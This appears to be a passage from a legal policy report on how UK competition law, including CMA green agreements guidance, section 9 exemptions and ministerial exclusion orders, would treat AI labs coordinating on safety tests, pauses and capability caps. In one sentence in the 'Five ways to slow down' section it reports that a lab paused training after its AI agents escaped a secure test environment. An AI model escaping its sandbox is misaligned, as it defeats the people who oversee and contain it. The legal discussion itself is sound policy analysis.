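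The guidance sorts agreements into those that are unlikely to restrict competition, those that might, and those that might but could qualify for exemption. The CMA's *Green agreements guidance*, a short summary for businesses, puts non-binding targets for a whole industry in the first group, provided each firm remains free to decide how much it contributes. Competitors may also agree to phase out unsustainable products if this doesn't appreciably raise prices or reduce quality or choice for customers. By the same reasoning, AI labs could probably set a shared goal for safety testing, or agree to retire old models with a known flaw once good replacements exist.

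Competitors may even agree to buy only from sustainable suppliers. The CMA thinks such an agreement, though it resembles a boycott, is unlikely to restrict competition by object if it aims to remove unsustainable products from the supply chain and does not harm the parties' own competitors. Labs that agreed to rent computing power only from data centres with strong security could make a similar argument, but they would still have to examine the effects on the data centres they excluded.

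A green aim does not rescue price fixing or limits on innovation, which the CMA still regards as very likely to be unlawful.

### Whose benefits count

For most environmental agreements, the CMA keeps to the usual rule that the benefits must compensate the consumers who bear the cost. It reads the rule generously in one respect, by counting benefits that buyers value even if the product itself is no better. The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023), published that February, gives the example of furniture makers who stop using unsustainably grown wood, which makes furniture much more expensive. Buyers may accept the higher price because they don't want to contribute to deforestation. The furniture makers can count the value that buyers place on this, provided they have evidence such as a consumer survey. The CMA kept this position in the final version.

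This could help the labs in the invented example of a four-week delay, where subscribers lose £30 million and gain £20 million, so each is £1 worse off. If a sound survey showed that subscribers would pay at least £1 each to protect other people from the accident, the labs could argue that this benefit covers the shortfall. The consumer group Which? warned the CMA that people's willingness to pay tends to depend on how much money they have.

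For climate change agreements, the CMA goes further and counts the benefits to all UK consumers. If delivery companies agree to switch to electric vehicles, they can weigh the whole benefit of lower emissions against the harm to competition, including the benefit to people who never order a delivery.

Under that approach the four-week delay passes the fair share step, because the country's expected gain from the tests is £50 million and subscribers lose £30 million. Subscribers still end up worse off. The labs would also have to meet the other three conditions, which the CMA applies to climate agreements in the usual way.

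The CMA had to reconcile this approach with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Sainsbury's*. In a footnote to the draft, the CMA pointed out that the retailers who paid card fees and the shoppers who received rewards were essentially separate groups. By contrast, a safer climate benefits society as a whole, including the customers who pay more. The same reasoning would apply equally to preventing an AI accident that could harm anyone in the country.

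A court might not accept the reasoning for either. The Supreme Court did not say that an agreement may leave customers worse off overall if they belong to a larger group that gains. The CMA seems to have allowed for this, because it added that in any event it would not prioritise enforcement against climate agreements that met its requirements. That promise does not bind a court hearing a customer's claim for damages.

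### The open door

The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against agreements that follow its green agreements guidance. Businesses that are still unsure can ask the CMA for informal guidance before they go ahead, under its open-door policy. Trade associations and charities can ask on their behalf. The CMA expects applicants to assess their own agreement first. It then carries out a quick review and may suggest changes.

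The CMA normally publishes a summary of the result. According to Freshfields' *Antitrust & ESG* (2023), businesses need credible reasons for asking the CMA to redact or delay the summary. A lab might have such a reason if publication would reveal a security flaw.

If the CMA raises no concerns, or the parties deal with those it raises, it will not fine them or seek to disqualify their directors, even if it later decides that the agreement was unlawful. The parties lose this protection if they withheld information that would have made a material difference, and they must keep the agreement under review. The CMA cannot prevent private claims, but Freshfields notes that the CMA may intervene in a claim about an agreement on which it gave informal guidance.

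### What the CMA has decided so far

Three published opinions show how the policy works in practice.

The CMA (2023) gave its first informal guidance on a green agreement to the Fairtrade Foundation, which wanted supermarkets to buy extra bananas, coffee and cocoa from selected producers for three to five years. Fairtrade hoped that longer commitments would give farmers the security to invest in greener methods. The CMA thought the plan was unlikely to raise competition concerns because it covered less than 15% of UK banana imports and smaller shares of coffee and cocoa, and each supermarket would still set its own retail prices. Fairtrade also said that third parties would collect any data needed to run the scheme. The CMA declined to consider non-environmental benefits to producers.

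The conservation charity WWF-UK made a more ambitious proposal. In 2022, five supermarkets had jointly committed that suppliers responsible for at least half of each supermarket's supply chain emissions would set net zero targets. WWF-UK wanted to raise the share to 80%. Supermarkets would reward suppliers that complied, for example with better payment terms, and penalise those that didn't, perhaps by refusing to stock their products. Each supermarket would choose the suppliers and the penalties for itself. The participating supermarkets had about 60% of the UK grocery market.

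In its opinion, the CMA (2024) found that the proposal did not have the object of restricting competition and that the risk of significant harm was probably low. It could not rule out some harm, because a few suppliers might face high costs or leave the market. It therefore considered the section 9 conditions and counted the climate benefits to all UK consumers. WWF-UK could not say exactly how far its proposal would cut emissions. The CMA used an indicative estimate of about 7 million tonnes a year by 2030 and valued the cuts at the Treasury's standard carbon values. This gave a central figure of £2.2 billion a year in 2030, rising to £6.1 billion in 2050. Although the CMA warned that the true benefits were likely to be lower, it did not expect to take enforcement action.

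That result would encourage labs more if their agreements did as little harm. The CMA accepted rough figures partly because it saw little harm for the benefits to outweigh. The four-week delay would make every subscriber wait for every new model, so the CMA would probably want a much firmer estimate of what the tests achieve.

The third opinion deals with a problem that labs would also face if they chose one company to test their models. The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association with about 1,000 member companies, wanted to recommend a single platform for rating suppliers' environmental and social records, which a company called Verisio would run at first. Verisio's competitors include Achilles, the firm that successfully challenged Network Rail's insistence on a single checking scheme.

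The CMA (2025) worried that the recommendation would shut out other rating companies, and that the chosen one could then raise its fees or let its service decline. After talking to the CMA, the federation added safeguards. It would hold a competition for the role within 24 months and regularly after that, and would share the supplier questionnaire with rival rating companies. Suppliers and merchants could also move their data to another provider at no extra cost. The CMA made equal terms for non-members a condition of its guidance and said the federation should publish the method for scoring answers. With these protections, the CMA considered the risk of significant harm low and did not expect to take enforcement action.

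Labs could copy most of those safeguards. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would seem much less legally risky if rival testers could use the same questions and scoring method and a lab could take its results elsewhere. Publishing the questions might be unwise, though, because a developer could train a model to pass the test.

The CMA's open-door process is also slow by the standards of the AI industry. WWF-UK asked for guidance in March 2023, before the CMA had finalised the policy, and received its opinion almost a year later. The Builders Merchants Federation waited more than 13 months and revised its proposal while it waited. Leading labs can release several models in that time, so they would do better to ask about a permanent testing scheme than about one launch.

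### Is catastrophic AI risk like climate change?

The CMA gave three main reasons for treating climate change as exceptional: the size of the risk, the degree of public concern, and the binding commitments that successive governments had made. According to HSF Kramer, the final guidance also requires parties to show that the benefits of their agreement are in line with legally binding requirements or established national or international targets.

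The potential harm from AI is plausibly comparable in size to the harm from climate change. The draft guidance describes climate harms as likely to have devastating effects inside and outside the UK, and "immeasurable long-term effects on the whole planet" after certain tipping points. People who fear that humans could lose control of advanced AI describe a danger of the same kind. But they disagree far more than climate scientists do about how likely it is.

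Public concern about AI would be easier to establish, but the labs would need UK evidence as strong as the evidence on climate change. When the CMA consulted on its draft green agreements guidance, Which?'s *CMA consultation on Draft guidance* reported that three-quarters of UK consumers were somewhat or very concerned about climate change.

AI safety has no good substitute for the binding commitments on climate change. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a statutory target for emissions, which Parliament tightened in 2019 to net zero by 2050, and the UK has signed the Paris Agreement. No UK statute requires the country to reduce the risk from AI by a set amount or by a set date. The promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary and don't set a common target.

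Measurement is a bigger problem still. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and the Treasury publishes a price for it. In the WWF-UK case, the high value for 2030 was £442 a tonne, three times the low value of £147. AI safety has evaluation scores, incident reports and expert forecasts, but there is no accepted way to convert them into pounds. Estimates of the risk from AI also differ by much more than a factor of three.

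AI resembles climate change most closely in the way competition can discourage caution. A business that gives up fossil fuels may face higher costs than its rivals, so it may wait for them to move first. The CMA calls this first-mover disadvantage, and thinks that counting only the benefits to consumers in the affected market could stop firms from solving it together. A lab that delays a model on its own faces a similar disadvantage if its customers would switch to rivals.

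The CMA's treatment of biodiversity suggests how it would respond. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked it to extend the climate approach to every agreement that mitigates major environmental harm with worldwide effect, and the consultancy Frontier Economics also wanted the approach to cover other environmental agreements. The CMA acknowledged that fighting biodiversity loss was broadly analogous to fighting climate change in many respects, but it refused because the causes of biodiversity loss are more diverse. Freshfields reports that the CMA promised to keep the point under review.

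AI risks have varied causes too, including misuse by criminals, theft by spies and models acting in ways nobody intended. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so it may be easier to trace a reduction in risk to an agreement between them than the recovery of a species to an agreement between food producers. The CMA still seems unlikely to give AI the treatment it refused to biodiversity, which at least fell within the subject of the guidance.

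A UK law with clear safety requirements would strengthen the labs' case for similar guidance. The UK had a statutory climate target for 15 years before the CMA relied on it in its green agreements guidance. But a law that required particular tests would leave the labs with less to agree among themselves.

### Narrower forms of comfort

The CMA has options short of full guidance. In November 2023 it issued a statement on combination therapies, in which patients take medicines from more than one company. Drug companies may need to negotiate with each other before they can offer such a treatment to the NHS at an acceptable price, and competitors normally avoid talking about prices. The CMA said it would not prioritise investigations into these talks if the companies followed a set procedure and met its conditions. It has also discussed with universities how they can collaborate without breaking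 competition law.

The medicines statement may be a better model for AI than the green guidance, because it deals with one practical problem and doesn't depend on a new view of whose benefits count. A similar statement could cover tests of unreleased models, provided a trustee handled the results and nobody involved in pricing or launches saw them.

Labs already have a way to ask the CMA for similar guidance. Its August 2025 guide, *Collaborating with other businesses*, invites evidence of deterred cooperation, particularly from the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, which include digital technology. The guide mentions requests for informal guidance only for environmental agreements, so a lab could not yet expect an individual opinion. But a lab could describe a specific test that its lawyers had stopped, which would be more useful to the CMA than a general complaint about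 uncertainty.

### The dispute over special treatment

Most of the public argument about special treatment for AI safety concerns US law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of an investigation can deter labs even from cooperation that would survive one. He suggests that this may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only public models in 2025. He wants the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and to add explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. He would also like Congress to amend a law on joint research so that it protects limits on output, provided they respond to a specific danger, are temporary and are open to review.

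Other American experts are warier. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, published the views of a panel of antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another preferred guidance to legislation because the authorities can amend or withdraw it when technology changes. The same contributor argued that the authorities should not weigh safety against competition at all, because doing so is beyond their remit and expertise. The answers are useful for their arguments, but the Chamber chose the panel, so they may not show how common each view is among experts.

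Some critics doubt the labs' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), an article in the American magazine Washington Monthly, calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration expressed a similar suspicion with its "moat-digging" jibe.

The objection to weighing safety against competition has less force in the UK, because section 9 already requires the CMA and the courts to consider whether an agreement's benefits justify its restrictions. The worry about setting a precedent applies more directly. In its draft, the CMA explains that the usual fair share rule guards against trading off competition with other public policy goals and leaving some consumers worse off. Which? supported special treatment for climate agreements and thought the CMA had largely struck the right balance, but warned against "a harmful weakening of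 competition law". If the CMA also made an exception for AI safety, supporters of biodiversity agreements would have good reason to ask for one too.

Suspicion of the labs' motives is also a reason to be careful about the open-door policy. The CMA does not check the facts applicants give it, and in the WWF-UK case it did not ask suppliers for their views. That may be acceptable when a conservation charity makes the request. If the largest labs proposed a safety scheme, the CMA should hear from smaller developers and business customers before offering any reassurance.

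With that change, the CMA could reasonably extend its open-door policy to AI safety agreements without adopting the climate rule on benefits. Fairtrade's plan needed no exemption, and the builders' merchants reduced most of the risk through safeguards. Many hazard warnings and some joint tests could likewise be acceptable without the climate rule. The rule would matter most for agreements that leave customers worse off, such as a joint delay, but the labs have the least reliable evidence for those agreements.

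## Would an agreed pause or capability cap be lawful?

If rival labs simply agreed to stop work or to keep every model below a common capability level, the agreement would probably be unlawful. An agreement to pause work over a specific danger after a model fails a test has a better chance of being lawful. Both conclusions are inferences from cases in other industries.

Section 2(2) of the Competition Act gives examples of agreements that Chapter I prohibits, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". A delayed release limits production, a pause in training limits technical development, and a cap on computing power limits investment. Labs would struggle to argue that such limits are outside the Act's scope, but a claimant would still have to show that the agreement had the object or effect of restricting competition.

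### Is a pause a restriction by object?

A pause makes customers wait for better models, so it partly resembles the limits on output and payments to delay a launch that the Horizontal Guidance lists as restrictions by object. The CMA adds that a restriction by object needs no direct link to consumer prices. Labs therefore could not defend a pause by showing that subscription prices had stayed the same. They compete mainly on what their models can do, so agreeing not to improve them is rather like agreeing on prices in another industry.

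Labs would reply that a court must look at an agreement's content, objectives and context, and that a pause differs from an ordinary limit on output in all three. Under a pause, labs would still compete for customers with their existing models. Its aim is to prevent accidents. The product is also unusual, because a dangerous model could harm people who never bought it.

They could add that courts reserve the object category for conduct that is very likely to do harm. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), a case about French payment cards, the EU's Court of Justice explained that proof of effects is unnecessary for cartels because experience shows that they reduce output and raise prices. Nobody has comparable experience of AI pauses from which to infer their effects.

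The argument about context seems the strongest of these, but it may not be enough. Labs that point to the benefits of a pause must raise a reasonable doubt about whether it harms competition enough to count as a restriction by object. If they succeed, the case depends on the effects of the pause. They seem more likely to succeed with a two-week pause on one training method than with an open-ended halt.

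### How much does a good purpose help?

A good purpose helps less than labs might hope, as several decided cases show.

The guidance cites a 1983 EU judgment about washing machines in Belgium. Manufacturers, importers and water suppliers had agreed on a label to show that machines met rules protecting the public water supply, and the scheme hindered independent importers. The court found that the agreement's purpose was to restrict competition, even though it also protected public health.

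In the Irish beef case, the largest processors planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with firms that stayed in the market paying others to leave. They argued that they were rescuing an industry in crisis, but this did not make the scheme lawful.

A British case about golf clubs is just as discouraging. Ping, a manufacturer, stopped two retailers from selling its clubs online because it wanted customers to have them fitted in person. The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that the aim was genuine but still found a restriction by object, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020.

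Labs' statements could also make their purpose less clear. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was explaining why a lab would find it hard to slow down alone, but a claimant would read the phrase as a promise that no lab's market position would suffer.

A safety purpose helps labs more when a court considers the section 9 exemption, because they can then rely on the accidents they can prove the pause or cap would prevent.

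### Paroxetine and the price of delay

Paroxetine is an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Seroxat. Other companies were preparing cheaper generic versions, and GSK accused them of infringing its patents. Between 2001 and 2004, GSK agreed to give them more than £50 million in payments and other benefits, and they delayed entering the market independently. After independent generic versions arrived at the end of 2003, average prices fell by more than 70% in two years.

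In 2016 the CMA fined the companies nearly £45 million, including £37.6 million for GSK. On appeal, the Tribunal asked the EU court how to classify such deals. The court held in *Generics (UK)* (2020) that such deals restrict competition by object if the payment has no explanation except the parties' commercial interest in not competing. In 2021 the Tribunal upheld the main findings but reduced the fines to about £27 million.

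This test is fairly favourable to labs. If no money changes hands, a pause lacks the feature that made the paroxetine deals unlawful, and safety provides another explanation for it. But a claimant could argue that the labs compensate each other in kind, since each avoids competition from the others' next models in return for holding back its own. A fund to compensate labs for lost sales would make that argument much stronger.

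GSK's deals also brought customers some benefit, because the generic companies sold limited amounts of GSK's own product. The EU court did not think that minimal and uncertain benefits changed the classification. Labs would need to show more than a general hope that extra time makes models safer.

### Two agreements not to do better

The European Commission's 2021 decision on car makers is closer to AI because it concerned technology. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go further between refills. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 and agreed on tank sizes.

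The European Commission reasoned that this conduct could, by its nature, restrict competition to clean exhaust beyond what the law required, and that it therefore limited technical development and customers' choice. The fines totalled €875,189,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel (EU Reporter, *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*).

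It was the first EU cartel decision to rest solely on a restriction of technical development, according to DieselNet. The Commission cut the fines by 20% for that reason, a reduction that Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* also mentions. Labs could hope for a similar reduction in the first case about an AI pause, but they could not expect the case's novelty to make the agreement lawful.

Signing a cap and quietly ignoring it may not protect a lab from a fine. BMW was fined even though, according to BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, it consistently built tanks well above the agreed sizes and the Commission recognised this.

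The CMA's vehicle recycling decision of April 2025 applied similar reasoning to advertising. UK law required at least 85% of a vehicle to be recyclable. The manufacturers agreed not to advertise a higher figure even if their cars achieved one. Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel* calls this a "gentleman's agreement". All except Renault also agreed not to say how much recycled material their cars contained. The CMA objected that buyers could not compare the cars' green credentials, which also weakened competition between the manufacturers.

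The same decision covered a second agreement, under which manufacturers refused to pay companies for recycling their customers' old vehicles. That agreement ran from April 2004 to May 2018, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. The CMA treated both agreements as restrictions by object and imposed fines totalling £77,688,917, according to its *Car industry settles competition law case*. The Independent's *Carmakers and trade bodies fined almost £78m by UK watchdog* reports that Ford received the largest fine, £18.5 million, and that BMW was fined £11.1 million. Mercedes-Benz also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the conduct, according to GB News' *Major car brands fined £461million for 'colluding to restrict competition'*. Any lab that signed an unlawful pact would risk another signatory reporting it in the same way.

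Labs would be doing much what the car makers did if they agreed not to build stronger safeguards than a common standard required, or not to advertise better test results. A promise to keep quiet about a model's capabilities, perhaps to slow the race between labs, would raise the same problem.

A capability cap differs a little from the car makers' agreement, because they held back something that was purely good for the public, whereas a more capable model may bring both benefits and dangers. A closer comparison would be an agreement between car makers to limit top speed. A court might be less quick to condemn that without looking at its effects, although drivers who wanted a faster car would still have lost the choice.

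The car makers settled both cases, so no court tested the reasoning. The Commission's decision also came too late to be covered by section 60A, which imposes a duty to consider older EU decisions. Paroxetine is the strongest authority of the three, though its facts are the furthest from AI.

### Five ways to slow down

The legal risk depends heavily on how labs go about slowing down.

| Design | Is there an agreement? | Does it restrict competition? | Is an exemption plausible? |
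|---|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | No | Not under Chapter I | Not needed |
| Labs pledge publicly to pause if rivals do | Possibly, if rivals respond and then slow down | Probably by object | Unlikely |
| All pause after a failed evaluation | Yes, if they promised to | Perhaps only by effect, if the trigger is narrow | Yes, for a short and specific pause |
| Fixed capability cap | Yes | Probably by object | Unlikely |
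| Limit on training compute | Yes | Probably by object | Unlikely |

A lab takes the least legal risk by pausing alone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A lab in that position can announce the pause and give its reasons, but it should not first ask a rival whether the rival will stop too.

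If the lab is dominant, Chapter II could in theory apply, because limiting technical development "to the prejudice of consumers" is one of the Act's examples of abuse. The CMA seems very unlikely to bring such a case over a genuine response to an accident.

Several labs could also pause at about the same time without breaking the law. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the EU court held that parallel conduct does not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. After a serious accident at one lab, the others would have good reasons of their own to stop and check their models.

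### When a public pledge becomes coordination

A public pledge is riskier if it depends on what rivals do. Suppose Lab A announces that it will stop training larger models for three months if Labs B and C do the same. B and C say they agree, and all three stop. The CMA could call that a concerted practice even if nobody signed anything or met in private, because A told its rivals what it would do and what it wanted in return, and they accepted and acted accordingly.

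According to the CMA, a public statement restricts competition by object if it brings customers no clear benefit but signals how competitors should act, or how the speaker will react to them. In one of its examples, four suppliers with 70% of a market post future prices on their websites and often revise them before they take effect. Their executives comment publicly on how the other suppliers should change their prices. Although the suppliers say they are informing investors, the CMA thinks this conduct is probably a restriction by object, partly because the comments could help the suppliers understand how they would reward or punish each other.

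Labs that discuss each other's pace in essays and interviews are in a somewhat better position. The public and governments have an interest in hearing about the dangers of AI, and rivals learn little from a call for the industry to slow down unless it gives dates or amounts. The risk grows as the statements become more specific. The CMA also says an announcement is less likely to bring benefits if it does not commit the firm towards its customers, and a pledge that lapses whenever a rival moves ahead commits the firm to very little.

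The legal risk of a pledge therefore depends heavily on the condition attached to it. A lab can pledge not to release a model that fails a particular test and rely only on its own evidence, but if it pledges to hold a model back until its rivals agree to wait, its decision depends on competitors. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators was legally safer because it was not conditional on what competitors did.

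A lab that has asked for or accepted a competitor's public disclosure may be part of a concerted practice. It can reduce the risk by saying publicly that it sets its own schedule, or by reporting the disclosure to the CMA. Matching a rival's safety measure is less risky than matching its delay, because adding an evaluator does not by itself keep a product off the market.

The American lawsuit shows how claimants may piece such statements together. According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), the plaintiffs begin their account in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, with a statement about competitive pressure signed by senior employees of several labs. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

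### A pause triggered by a failed evaluation

The developmental pause on Felstead's list of ways labs might cooperate comes from Alaga and Schuett (2023). Their paper *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme with these steps:

1. Labs test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and pause related work.
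4. The labs study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. They resume work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, the labs promise each other that they will pause. In the third, one auditor tests every lab's models, and in the fourth, the law requires labs to test and pause. They think the scheme is promising but name antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

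UK law would treat a pause very differently depending on how it came about. If a lab publishes a failed test and each competitor decides for itself what to do, there may be no agreement. A promise between labs to pause together is certainly an agreement, even if they use a shared auditor. If UK law imposed a duty to pause, the Chapter I prohibition would not apply to the conduct that duty required.

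The promised version is the most interesting because labs could adopt it without waiting for Parliament. When the labs sign, nobody knows whether anyone will have to stop, and if no model fails, every lab can release what it likes. That makes the agreement harder to call harmful by nature than an ordinary pause, since it looks more like a joint plan for product recalls than a limit on output.

This argument works only if the trigger is narrow. Suppose Lab A finds that its new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and traces the ability to a particular training dataset. Labs B and C could reasonably hold back models trained on the same data while they check them. If the agreement also stopped them from working on a coding assistant that lacked that ability, the safety reason would justify only part of the restriction.

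Labs might also argue that the pause is an ancillary restraint, needed for their joint testing. That argument could cover a promise not to release the model being tested until the test is over, if the test would otherwise be impossible. It would not easily cover a pause on other labs' models.

The labs would probably need the section 9 exemption, and they would have a better case than for any other joint pause because a failed test is evidence of a specific fault, so they would not have to rely on a general forecast of disaster. A court would still ask why each lab could not run the same test on its own model and stop only if that model failed. The labs' best answer would be that, until they understood the fault, the test might miss it in other models.

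A lab that was falling behind could abuse the scheme by announcing a failed evaluation to hold up the leaders. An independent evaluator should therefore confirm each failure and decide which models it affects. The labs should also agree on the tests before anyone knows whose model will fail. The evaluator should describe the hazard to the other labs without naming the lab that found it.

### Caps on capability and compute

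Under a fixed capability cap, labs would agree on a measure of capability and promise that none of their models will exceed a certain score. This would restrict competition on the quality that matters most to many customers. A court would probably find a restriction by object, for much the same reason as the Commission did in the emissions case.

Exemption looks unlikely for three reasons. A cap based on a single score would block a model strong at medical research as well as one strong at hacking. Better safeguards might also make a model above the cap safe to use, in which case the cap would not be indispensable. And if every leading lab signed, none could offer a model above the cap, so competition for the most advanced models would end.

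Labs could soften the cap by letting a model exceed it after passing agreed safety tests. The agreement would then work like a common standard. It would remain legally risky if labs were bound to follow it, but the first lab to solve the safety problem could still win customers by releasing its model before the others.

A limit on training compute restricts an input. The Irish beef processors also agreed to reduce capacity and left firms free to set their own prices, but their agreement was still found to restrict competition. Labs could argue that a compute limit leaves more room for competition than a capability cap, since each could still look for ways to get more from the same chips. The limit would favour labs with the most efficient methods and hold back those whose main advantage was money.

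The limit would also be a crude safety measure. It could block harmless models that need a lot of compute and, as training methods improve, allow dangerous ones that need less. That would make it hard to show that the restriction is indispensable. In practice, though, an outsider can check chip use more easily than capability.

If labs wanted either kind of cap across the whole industry, they would be safer asking Parliament for a law or ministers for an exclusion order than relying on their own agreement. Executives who negotiated such an agreement would also have to consider the separate cartel offence.

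### Duration, verification and exit

A short pause is easier to defend than a long one, both because it does less harm and because the reason for a restriction can expire. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2009 that racecourses could sell their media rights collectively to help a new company enter a market with one established firm. It added that the position might be different once the licences expired, because the newcomer would no longer need the protection. A pause should likewise end when the tests or repairs that justified it are finished, and it should have a fixed final date, with a fresh assessment if the labs want to extend it.

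Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. A pause that long would be far harder to exempt than the four-week delay in the earlier hypothetical. That delay cost ten million subscribers £30 million, and at the same weekly rate a one-year pause would cost them £390 million. If subscribers bore 40% of the harm from a £5 billion accident, the pause would have to cut the chance of the accident by 19.5 percentage points to compensate them. For an accident costing the UK £50 billion, a cut of about two points would be enough. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would help to justify a longer pause if labs could prove it.

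He describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. They could act as trustees, reporting only whether each lab had complied.

Using an evaluator would not make an unlawful pause lawful, and the evaluator could itself be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run cartels in chemicals it did not sell. In the recycling case, the CMA fined both trade associations, which had chaired meetings and intervened when manufacturers broke the agreed terms, according to CAR magazine's *EU and UK fine car makers millions over recycling scandal*. An evaluator that policed a pause would play a similar role, so it should take its own legal advice before accepting the job.

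The exit terms that best hold a pact together are also typical of cartels. If one lab breaks the pause, the others will want to resume at once, or they will lose customers for nothing. A competition authority could see the threat to resume as a punishment that deters labs from breaking the pause. Letting any lab leave at any time, for its own reasons and without a penalty, would be legally safer. A lab that wants to leave should not have to give its rivals private notice, since they would learn from it when to expect the lab's next model. It could inform the evaluator in confidence and announce its decision to everyone at the same time.

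## Can ministers exclude AI coordination from the prohibition?

Ministers can exclude a safety agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by making a public policy exclusion order, even if the agreement is a joint pause that would fail the section 9 conditions. These orders are secondary legislation and can take effect within a day. Ministers made at least thirteen between 2006 and 2022, on subjects including warships, petrol, supermarkets and Premier League football, but none of the thirteen was about AI.

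### The power in paragraph 7

Paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998* lets the Secretary of State exclude agreements if "satisfied that there are exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" for doing so. An order can cover one agreement or a class of them, and can limit the exclusion to particular circumstances. Ministers can also exclude conduct from Chapter II.

The Act doesn't define "exceptional" or "compelling", and the minister makes the decision. A rival or customer could ask for judicial review, but the court would consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the order was a good idea. Paragraph 7 doesn't require ministers to consult anyone. A block exemption, by contrast, starts with a recommendation from the CMA, which must first publish its proposal and consider the responses.

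The minister can also ignore the fair share condition. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, subscribers lost £30 million, and a court could count only the £20 million of benefits that reached them. A minister could count all £50 million of benefits, or rely on a danger that nobody can put a monetary value on.

Parliament has little say over a paragraph 7 order. The order normally follows the negative procedure, so it stands unless either House votes to annul it, which very rarely happens. MPs and peers cannot amend it. Section 3 gives ministers a milder power, to add exclusions for agreements that do not generally harm competition or that other competition rules suit better, yet both Houses must approve those orders first. Ministers may choose this stricter procedure for a paragraph 7 order too, and they should do so for a pause affecting millions of customers.

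Ministers can also make an order retrospective, so that the prohibition is treated as never having applied to an agreement. Labs could therefore respond to an emergency over a weekend and receive protection the following week, though until then they would be relying on a minister's willingness to grant it. Such an order could in principle cover the talks that OpenAI held with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. British customers would then lose any claims arising from those talks, which is a good reason for ministers to backdate an order only to the start of a genuine emergency.

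### Legal duties, treaties and informal requests

Two neighbouring paragraphs of the Schedule cover conduct that the state requires. Paragraph 5 excludes an agreement from Chapter I to the extent that the parties made it to comply with a legal requirement. The requirement must come from legislation in force in the UK, or from one of two Brexit agreements with direct legal effect here. Regulations and directions made under an Act also count. If Parliament empowered a regulator to order labs to pause, or required labs to have their models tested, they would need no exclusion order for agreements they made in order to comply.

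Under paragraph 6, ministers may exclude agreements if they consider it appropriate in order to avoid a conflict between the Act and an international obligation of the UK. This test is easier to meet than the one in paragraph 7, which requires exceptional and compelling reasons. But a treaty wouldn't protect labs automatically, because ministers would still have to make an order, and there would have to be a conflict to avoid. A treaty that obliged the UK to let labs coordinate their own limits on training large models might create a conflict, but an obligation on the UK to limit training would not obviously do so, because Parliament could impose the limit by law.

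Suppose the technology secretary telephones the heads of four labs and asks them to delay their next models by a month, and they agree. Paragraph 5 doesn't apply because the request has no statute behind it, and paragraph 6 doesn't apply because the UK has no international obligation to secure the delay. A telephone call isn't an order under paragraph 7 either. The labs have therefore agreed a pace limit and would have to defend it like any other. They should ask the minister for a legal direction or an order before agreeing.

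### Warships, missiles and submarines

Ministers first used paragraph 7 for defence, when *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* excluded agreements on maintaining and repairing the Royal Navy's surface warships. The order is barely a page long and has no list of approved firms, no duty to report agreements and no end date. Its main limit is that an agreement may restrict competition only in the market for that work.

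The 2007 order of the same name covered guided weapons and had stricter conditions for who could benefit. A firm needed a relevant skill and a contract with the Secretary of State making it a member of "Team CW" (CW is short for complex weapons). The order excluded the team's conduct from Chapter II as well as Chapter I. Ministers revoked it from 30 December 2011, according to BAILII's *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011*.

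The next order, made in 2008, covered nuclear submarines. It allowed companies with certain core skills to make agreements with the government and each other if the purpose was to protect the UK's essential security interests. The Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2008* (2008) explains that the Ministry of Defence wanted BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Babcock Marine to share commercially sensitive information, and accepts that this would infringe Chapter I where the companies were actual or potential competitors. The government thought an order necessary even though it was both the customer and a party to the collaboration. Labs invited by the AI Security Institute to swap sensitive test results should be at least as careful.

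The ministry consulted for twelve weeks. Respondents worried about competition among smaller suppliers, the effect on innovation and the handling of sensitive information. In response, the government narrowed the order to leave out equipment and systems for which competition was healthy. It estimated that the collaboration could save between £32 million and £132 million a year, though it called the figures indicative. It also promised a formal review of the order after three years.

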